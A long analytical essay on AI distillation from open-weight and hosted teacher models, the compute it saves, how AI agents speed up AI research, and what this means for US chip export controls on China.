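Here p is the teacher's softened probabilities, q is the student's, y is the correct answer and q′ is the student's probabilities at T = 1. H is the cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature shrinks the first term's corrections by a factor of T², and multiplying by T² restores them. The weight λ sets how much the teacher counts relative to the correct answers. The best results generally came from giving the correct answers much less weight than the teacher.

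On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the usual way, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the larger one's probabilities. When a smaller network was trained this way on images with every 3 removed, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after one number was adjusted to correct for the missing digit. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities the larger network gave for images of other digits.

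A teacher language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. The student normally needs the same vocabulary so that its probabilities can be compared with the teacher's token by token.

### Training on the teacher's writing

Most people now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which a developer collects the teacher's answers to a large number of questions, including any written reasoning, and uses them for supervised fine-tuning. The student learns to predict the next token as usual, with the teacher's token counted as the correct one. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's February 2026 Interconnects post, suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name. The student gets less information from each token this way, but the developer needs only text, and the two models can have different designs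 and token vocabularies.

In a newer method, the student model generates text and the teacher model scores each token. Moonshot used this method to combine K3's nine teachers. In practice, a developer needs the teacher's weights to do this, because hosted models rarely return probabilities for text they didn't generate.

### What an open-weight teacher offers

Customers of hosted closed models get text but, according to Interconnects, not the probabilities that the original form of distillation requires. Many of the companies hosting these models also hide the models' reasoning. Google showed users the reasoning of its Gemini models but quickly stopped, probably for fear of distillation. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026) that answers without the reasoning behind them are very hard to train on.

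Anyone who runs R1 or K3 on their own chips can read all of the model's reasoning and the probability it assigns to every possible next token. They can query it as much as their chips' capacity allows, and no company can change the model partway through the project or cut off their access.

Open-weight models are also easier to train on lawfully, because American developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. Sequoia Capital gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American company that pretrained its model Inkling itself but started the supervised fine-tuning with text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company had no equivalent lawful way to train on the outputs of GPT or Claude. If Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on Claude's outputs, as Anthropic alleges, Inkling may have acquired some of Claude's abilities indirectly.

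The main disadvantage of open-weight teachers is quality, since the best ones have recently trailed the best closed models by four to eight months, depending on the measure. But a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Teams that build fully open models have found it very hard to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. He adds that open models may be easier to distil from.

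### How much compute a teacher uses

Suppose a developer wants 100 billion tokens of text from a model like DeepSeek's R1, which uses 37 billion active parameters per token. At two operations per active parameter, writing the whole set takes

2 × 37 billion × 100 billion ≈ 7 × 10²¹ operations.

That is 0.2% of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. Counting operations understates the chip time needed, because chips generate text at low utilisation.

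DeepSeek's own records allow a better estimate. For R1's supervised fine-tuning, the company made about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens, and used the same set to train its student models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that making them took 5,000 H800-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.8 × 10²² operations in that time, and generating the saved tokens took about 3 × 10²⁰, or under 2% of that. Actual utilisation was higher because DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and discarded the wrong ones. But a developer planning a project cares about chip-hours per usable token, which should include the time spent on discarded answers.

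At DeepSeek's rate, generating 100 billion usable tokens would take about 116,000 H800-hours and cost $230,000 at $2 an hour. Training R1's base model, V3, cost $5.576 million at the same price, or about 2.8 million H800-hours (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Generating the tokens therefore takes about 4% as much chip time as training V3, some twenty times the share suggested by the operation count. Even so, the 760 H100s that a Chinese company can rent at one foreign site without a licence would finish in about six days. Training a student with 32 billion parameters on those tokens takes more operations, 1.9 × 10²², but only about 15,000 H100-hours, because training keeps the chips much busier.

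Records of agents at work take more compute to generate, because the teacher model has to process a long history at every step. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for K3, a server with eight B300s produces 250 to 500 tokens a second for agents, so a hundred such servers would need three to seven weeks to generate 100 billion tokens.

These estimates also leave out trial and error. Lambert, who worked on the Allen Institute's fully open Olmo 3, says the team used millions of GPU-hours on synthetic data, partly on the American supercomputer Frontier. The final run for the 32-billion-parameter model took 1,024 H100s for 56 days, or 1.4 million H100-hours. Frontier's chips are older and slower than H100s, so the figures are hard to compare, but preparing the synthetic data may well have used as much computing as the training.

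With the weights, a developer can also run a teacher over text that already exists and record its probabilities for every token. The chips can then process thousands of tokens at once, as they do in pretraining. Running R1 over the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3 would take about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, or 350,000 H100-hours at 35% utilisation. That would add roughly 40% to the pretraining operations of a 32-billion-parameter student. Meta did something comparable when it trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one. Epoch AI thinks a company with only outside access to a teacher would find this hard to copy.

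### What DeepSeek's students gained

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also published six student models built on open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for R1, the four students built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and two leading closed models from 2024 that did not reason at length. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

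| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | unpublished | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |
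| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unpublished | 16.0% | 78.3% | 65.0% |

The smallest student, which would fit on a phone, beat both closed models in mathematics but scored little better in science than the 25% it would get by guessing. Factors other than size also mattered, since a student built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with fewer than half as many parameters.

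Students are also easier to run. At 4 bits per parameter, R1's 671 billion parameters take up about 340 gigabytes, while the 32-billion-parameter student takes up 16 and fits on one good gaming card. The saving is mostly in memory, since R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, close to the student's 32 billion. For a country short of high-bandwidth memory, the memory saving may matter as much as the saving in training.

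DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems, without a teacher, the model scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA. The distilled version scored 72.6% and 62.1%. DeepSeek concluded that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. This is probably the clearest evidence of how much a teacher helps, because both versions started from the same model.

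Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary Qwen model would need to match the students' scores. The estimate was several times more on GPQA and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. A footnote attributes these gains to training on the teacher's full probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. The result is therefore evidence about the weaker form of distillation, which also works with hosted teachers. Students trained on full probabilities might do better.

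### From Olmo 3 to a general estimate

Scores on one or two tests are a poor guide to a model's general ability, so Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, which its developers tested on a wide range of tasks. The Allen Institute fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version on about 2.25 million examples. Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B wrote most of the reasoning for mathematics, code and instruction-following, and R1 wrote most of the conversation and safety examples. Much of the mathematics came from an existing public set of 1.2 million examples in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Keh and colleagues, 2025), so the institute did not have to pay to generate all of the reasoning itself.

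Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 narrowed the gap to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about one-sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI goes further, saying Olmo 3 outperforms the best open models of its size on several benchmarks. An extended version of Olmo 3 did beat Qwen 3 on AIME 2025, 78.1% to 70.9%, and scored nearly twice as high on a test of following unusual instructions. But it lost on GPQA, 57.5% to 67.3%, and on a coding test, 83.3% to 90.2%.

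Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed, because better training text and methods could account for part of it. Ettinger and colleagues also believe that Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen 3 models by distilling its largest one. If so, the comparison is between two distilled models and provides little evidence of how an undistilled one would perform.

A third piece of evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distils from larger ones. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. The smaller models do much worse on some other tests, especially tests of factual recall.

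Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. At its central estimate of algorithmic progress, tenfold a year, a fourfold saving equals about seven months of progress. Distillation therefore significantly helps a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute, but doesn't close the gap. A company that wanted only mathematical ability could save far more.

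A published model spares its recipient one training run. It also reduces the compute the recipient would need to build other models, including ones with a different design, because they can be trained on the published model's outputs. The operations used to train such a model are only part of the compute behind it.

### What the student still has to do

Training on a teacher model's outputs cannot replace pretraining. DeepSeek's distilled models all started from base models that Alibaba or Meta had pretrained on trillions of tokens. Olmo 3's final training run took 56 days, of which pretraining took about 47 and fine-tuning, preference training and RL took the other nine. A developer that distils to avoid a large pretraining run needs someone else's base model as well as a teacher. If both are open-weight, the two downloaded models supply most of the operations embodied in the final model.

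Training on another model's outputs can also narrow a model's abilities. Ettinger and colleagues compared DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student with Qwen 2.5 32B, an ordinary assistant not trained on R1's outputs. The student did better on AIME 2024 (70.3% against 15.7%) and GPQA (61.8% against 44.6%), but worse at following unusual instructions (23.8% against 36.7%). In general conversation, it won 26.2% of comparisons against a fixed opponent, while Qwen won 81.9%. R1 itself does well in conversation, so this loss came from the choice of examples or from fine-tuning without any later correction, and a developer with more varied data could presumably avoid much of it. Knowledge is harder to recover because a smaller model can store less of it. Olmo 3's extended version scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, roughly the same as R1 in DeepSeek's own tests, but was about 14 points behind R1 on GPQA.

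Some gains may also be specific to the tests. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 70.3% on AIME 2024 but 56.3% on AIME 2025, which was held after its release. The new problems were probably harder, since Qwen 3 also fell by ten points, but the student fell by 14. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of agents, contains a more extreme case. Among specialised models with 32 billion parameters, OpenSWE-32B had the best score on a benchmark of software repairs, at 62.4%, but averaged only 11.3% over seven tests and scored zero on one about finance. SWE-Lego scored 51.0% on software repairs and averaged 34.7%. The comparison illustrates how narrow a model can become when a developer trains it on one kind of task, though it does not isolate the effect of distillation.

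Training on another model's outputs also stops helping after a while. When the Olmo team fine-tuned its model further on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B, the model got worse. The same text did help when the team paired each answer with a poor one from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better of the two. That raised Olmo's AIME 2025 score from 66.2% to 70.7%, and RL then raised it to 78.1%. RL also raised its score on following unusual instructions from 34.4% to 68.1%, but barely changed its GPQA score. The scores were still rising when the team ran out of compute and stopped RL.

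Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it did mainly because, in RL, another model's attempts cannot stand in for the student's own. Before developers scaled up RL, fine-tuning on a teacher's answers supplied a much larger share of the improvement over the base model. Now it mostly gets a model started in a new field, such as research-level physics, after which the developer still has to build tasks, filter data and run a great deal of RL. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly argues that training on a strong model's text is an efficient way to give a model its first ability to reason, especially late in pretraining, but is far from the main cause of Chinese companies' progress.

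Methods in which the student model generates text and the teacher model scores it blur this distinction, because the student learns from its own attempts and from the teacher at the same time. Open-weight teachers suit these methods particularly well, but generating the student's text still requires chips.

### The dispute over hosted teachers

American companies say that Chinese rivals distil their closed models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges targeted capabilities including reasoning, programming and tool use. When Anthropic released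 a new model while MiniMax was collecting exchanges, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day, which suggests that it saw value in switching to a better teacher immediately.

Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible and doubted that distillation was crucial to any of the three companies. He noted that quantity is a crude measure because training on a good model's outputs can unexpectedly make the new model worse.

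Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for chip controls, since distilling at scale requires advanced chips. That argument applies more to the student's pretraining and RL than to distillation itself. Claude generated its answers on chips that belonged to Anthropic or its cloud providers, and fine-tuning a model with 32 billion active parameters on 400 billion tokens would take 760 H100s less than four days. Pretraining and RL need far more compute, and chip controls restrict them whether or not the developer has a teacher. A company short of chips can use somebody else's by paying for a hosted model's answers. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute for anyone, and thinks that restricting chip sales would do much more than trying to stop distillation.

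The argument resumed when Moonshot released K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Interconnects judged that distilling closed American models had contributed relatively little to K3, if anything. Lambert later added that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been a teacher for K3. Both accounts could be right if the platform was meant for a later model. Fedasiuk wants the government to punish fraud without restricting distillation itself, and expects that ending unauthorised distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress".

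Evidence of such a slowdown appeared in November, when Reuters reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release that month of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One person familiar with the matter partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and said the new US rule on rented computing could delay the model further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not respond to Reuters, but in the same week it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times the size.

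Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Reuters reported Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access to theirs. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, a commentary from Interconnected, predicts that losing access to hosted teacher models will be a temporary setback, felt most by independent companies such as Moonshot. Large technology companies like Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data.

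A single anonymous source is weak evidence for why GLM-5.5 is late, and models of that size are often delayed for other reasons. But Z.ai has been able to download K3 since July and train on its outputs without anyone's permission. If safeguards on American models did delay GLM-5.5, then K3 was not a full substitute for those models, and a teacher model a few months ahead would have helped even a company that already had a strong open one.

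## Released models as a source of research capacity

Z.ai could have used K3 for engineering work as well as training on its outputs. A model that writes software can do part of the job of the engineers who train models, so a company that downloads one gets both a finished product and help with its next training run. In that case, a release adds to a country's training capacity as well as its stock of capabilities, and embodied compute understates what the recipient gets. How much it adds depends on how good open-weight models are at AI research, and on how useful extra research labor is without extra chips.

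### How a model speeds up the next training run

Suppose a developer wants to pretrain its next model with fewer operations. An engineer gives an agent that goal and the company's training code. The agent proposes a change, perhaps to how the routing network picks experts, and implements it. It then designs and runs the usual small trials, and the engineer decides from the results whether to adopt the change. Agents also repair crashed jobs, rewrite slow code and build practice tasks for RL.

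Each success works like extra chips. Ten independent improvements of 10% multiply to a gain of about 2.6 times, so a company with 760 H100s could train a model that would otherwise have needed nearly 2,000. Such gains make up algorithmic progress (see "How fast the compute in a trained model loses value"). A released model adds to research capacity if it helps the recipient find these improvements faster than its own staff would.

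### What AI does inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

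Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

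Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models for a better next step. The best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone wrong, the scores are more useful as a trend than as a comparison with people.

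OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still required people to step in at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

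The resulting speedup in research is harder to estimate. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview made people four times as productive, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

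People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR timed open-source programmers and found that AI made them 19% slower. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and found that AI made returning participants 18% faster and new ones 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The sample may have missed the programmers and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and the tools dated from late 2025, before Mythos Preview.

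The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

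### How the best open-weight models compare

METR measures the length of software tasks that models can do, based on how long each task takes skilled people. A model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Anthropic gives a time horizon of four minutes for its best model of March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls measurements beyond that length unreliable.

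Measurements of open-weight models are older than those of closed models. METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about level with the best models of late 2024. The last open-weight model METR added to its list before the summer of 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The best time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so if newer open models trail by four to eight months, they can do tasks roughly a quarter to half as long as the best closed models can.

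An open-weight model has matched leading closed models on PostTrainBench, a test of machine-learning engineering in which an agent fine-tunes four language models that are then evaluated on seven benchmarks. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports scores of 34.3% for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, 34.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.7% for Claude Fable 5. The 0.2-point gap between the first two is too small to matter, and it is odd that Fable 5, generally the stronger Claude model, scored lowest. Still, the test comes close to the work a recipient of the weights would want done.

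The best evidence on paper replication is indirect. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic says that AI systems went from scoring about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect scores fifteen months later, by March 2026 at the latest. With a lag of four to eight months, the best open-weight models have probably reached that level too.

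GLM-5.2 is weaker at other things that research requires. The Decoder reports that it scored about ten points below Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and well below it on one of two tests of software tool use. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. In April 2026, CAISI had judged another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier.

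Kimi K3 is stronger than either. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published at launch, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the count probably overstates K3's relative strength, but a company that downloads K3 clearly gets a model that is good at engineering.

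### Researchers and chips in one formula

An engineer with no chips to run experiments on is of limited use. Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Let L be the cognitive labour that goes into research, from people and AI agents together, and K the compute available for experiments. With equal weights on the two, research output R is

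R = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × K^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and extra labour adds nothing once compute runs short. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

L and K both start at 1, so R is also 1, and L then rises tenfold while K stays fixed. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, R = √(L × K), so output rises to √10, or about 3.2. At σ = ½, R = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ L + ½ ÷ K), so output rises to 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8. Even unlimited labour would only double the initial output in that case.

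The effect also depends on how much compute per researcher a company starts with. The last column of the table gives the effect of the same tenfold rise for a company that starts with a tenth as much, as a company under export controls might.

| Elasticity σ | L × 10 | L × 100 | L × 10, starting with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ½ | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 3.2 |
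| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 7.7 |

If labour and compute are strong complements, a released model helps companies short of chips least, because they already lack the compute to run all their researchers' experiments, but it helps them most if labour and compute are good substitutes.

### Estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two inputs must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. The paper's estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

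Whitfill and Wu then redefined K as research compute divided by training compute, to count how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the models it sells. A useful experiment has to be close to that size, and those models have grown. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. With this definition, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean compute and labor are perfect complements.

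The same data therefore support opposite answers. There are also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Many of the wages are inferred from job advertisements, and the staff counts mix researchers with everyone else. The weakest figure is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had a single report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs to the second estimate, the same in every observation. Epoch AI's figures, under which OpenAI spent about nine-tenths of its R&D compute on work other than the final runs of released models, also suggest a very different ratio, although the two sources may define training differently. An error in the ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were the same for every company and year,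 but nobody knows whether it was.

Earlier work did not settle the value of σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed σ = 1 in its main model of deep-learning research and then tested other values.

A dispute over Anthropic's productivity figures amounts to a disagreement about σ. Anthropic said that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, or about 40-fold if staff were right that they had become four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a guess of about fivefold. In the formula, 40 times the labour gives 1.95 times the output at σ = ½, and five times the labour gives 2.2 times the output at σ = 1. Neither side derived its figure this way, but Anthropic's is close to the formula's result for strong complements, and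 Redwood's is close to its result for Cobb–Douglas.

METR's later finding is consistent with both σ = ½ and σ = 1. If AI was responsible for 80% of a doubling, it multiplied the pace by about 1.7 or 1.8. A fourfold rise in labour would multiply it by 1.6 at σ = ½ and 2.0 at σ = 1, though the fourfold figure is a guess by the staff. Anthropic and OpenAI were also adding chips quickly while their agents improved, so their experience isn't good evidence about research with K held fixed.

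One episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is scarce there. In August the company restricted where staff could run its strongest model, Astra, and the following week the chips allocated to RL on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so they evidently had other experiments waiting for chips. This evidence is not conclusive, since any company that has paid for chips will find something to run on them, and the replacement experiments may have been worth less. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks.

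Anthropic's tests lend some support to the other side. When agents make training code run faster, their labour substitutes for compute. If a tenfold increase in labour also doubled the number of experiments each chip could run, output at σ = ½ would rise 3.3-fold instead of 1.8-fold. A 52-fold speedup of a small test program doesn't show how much agents could speed up a leading developer's code, which engineers have spent years tuning, though a less experienced company might gain more.

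### Why many copies of a weaker model fall short

The formula treats labour as a single quantity, as though a thousand copies of a weak model could replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects this assumption. In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them. People must do the rest, and because the tasks are complements, the human part holds back the whole. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited copies can raise output by no more than

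(1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well one research task can stand in for another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of the wider economy. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is about 6 times the output of people alone, and if it can do 80%, the ceiling is about 62 times.

An open model released a few months behind the best closed model could add much less research capacity. Tadepalli estimates from METR's data that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. At the recent rate, one doubling takes a little over four months. If the best closed model could do 80% of research tasks, an open model one doubling behind could do about 50%, and its ceiling, which running more copies could not raise, would be a tenth as high. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured on this scale what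 share of AI research models can do, and no company is near either ceiling.

Tadepalli asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or people. It did in 49% of his simulations, though he does not offer that figure as a probability. His model leaves out compute for experiments, so it cannot settle whether a chip shortage would stop a country that had strong AI researchers.

### What a release adds when chips are scarce

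If compute is the binding constraint, chip controls keep most of their force after a release. A Chinese company with K3 would have plenty of ideas and finished code but would have to wait for chips to test them. In the table, at σ = ½, ten times the labour raises research output by only about 10% for a company that starts with a tenth of the compute per researcher. The release would still give the Chinese company a useful product, but it would do little to help the company develop the next one.

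If labour is the constraint, releasing a model weakens export controls considerably. Ten times the labour then produces at least three times the output on the same chips, and the recipient doesn't have to hire anyone. That would matter most to countries with few experienced AI engineers, for whom chips are only one of several obstacles.

Agents also need chips, however, roughly 800 to 1,600 B300s for a thousand copies of K3 (see "The chips needed to run a released model"). If a company with 10,000 such chips used a tenth of them to get ten times the labour, its output would rise 3.0-fold at σ = 1 and 1.7-fold at σ = ½. A company with 1,000 chips would have almost none left for experiments. Heavy use of agents would also be expensive for a smaller company. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. At $600 a day, 300 researchers would use $45 million of AI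 over 250 working days, about a third of what MiniMax spent on all its R&D compute in a year. Running an open model on one's own chips should cost less than the list price of a closed one, but the money or the chips would still have to come out of the research budget.

A released model lets the recipient use its chips to do engineering work, as well as to run experiments and serve customers. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the recipient gains more from the release, but each additional chip is also worth more to it, so it loses more for each chip that export controls withhold.

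### Stronger models kept in-house

The developers with the most chips also have models that are better at AI research than any that can be downloaded. Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, before the company had released it, and OpenAI ran experiments on Astra months before customers could use a model of that name. Epoch AI pointed out in April that such companies can run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen their lead even if the gap in compute stayed the same. It called the gains at that time noticeable but not game-changing. METR estimated in the autumn that AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, which is already a larger effect.

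Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and, because of its in-house models, ten times the labour. Its research output is then ten times as high. If the follower downloads a model as good as the leader's and runs enough copies to match its labour, the ratio of the leader's output to the follower's falls to 3.2 at σ = 1 and 5.5 at σ = ½. But the leader has meanwhile trained a better model. If that model triples its labour, the ratio rises to 5.5 at σ = 1 and 8.3 at σ = ½. The follower does research 1.8 to 3.2 times as fast as before the release but is still far behind.

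## Should chip controls aim at existing models or at training capacity?

Whether a released model defeats chip controls depends on what a government wants the controls to limit. It might want to limit a rival's capability stock, the models the rival already has. An intelligence agency that downloads GLM 5.3 to look for flaws in Firefox is using its country's capability stock. Or the government might want to limit the rival's training capacity, its means of producing new models. Moonshot needed training capacity to follow Kimi K2 with K3.

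When Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026, the stock of AI capability immediately rose in every country with enough hardware to run the model, although the release gave none of them more chips. Recipients can use K3 to train other models or write training code, which increases their training capacity somewhat, but their existing chips limit the increase.

### What officials say the controls are for

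American officials have mostly talked about training capacity. In September 2022, three weeks before the first AI chip rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". BIS has justified its rules in similar terms, from the first chip controls to the November 2026 rule on rented computing, which targets Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes the stated goal as limiting China's ability to link chips into supercomputers. Egan writes that Washington's AI strategy, to the extent that it has one, rests on the assumption that a "chip moat" will keep China from catching up.

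The government has occasionally tried to control finished models instead. It did so on paper in January 2025, with the licence requirement for closed weights, and in practice in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, citing a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. According to an article in Lawfare, the government had previously applied export controls to training chips but never to a model.

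The reasons officials give for chip controls do not always match what the controls target. BIS limits training capacity because of what the resulting models could do, such as help design weapons or break into computers, but a downloaded model can do some of this as well as one trained domestically. Officials who worry mainly about such abilities should therefore care a great deal about model releases, while those who worry that a rival's army or economy will run millions of agents should care more about chips.

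### Whether weights need controls too

People who fear particular AI abilities object that the United States gives up chip sales and strains its alliances to keep computing power from a rival, but lets anyone give that rival models trained with such computing power for free. Robert May, in a white paper for the National Security Policy Center (2025), noted that code repositories, open-weight models and distillation all fall outside the licensing system. He added that it is nearly impossible to show what a recipient will do with a weights file, and urged policymakers to look for ways to regulate such transfers. A LessWrong post calls the January 2025 control on weights "largely symbolic" because it exempted every published model.

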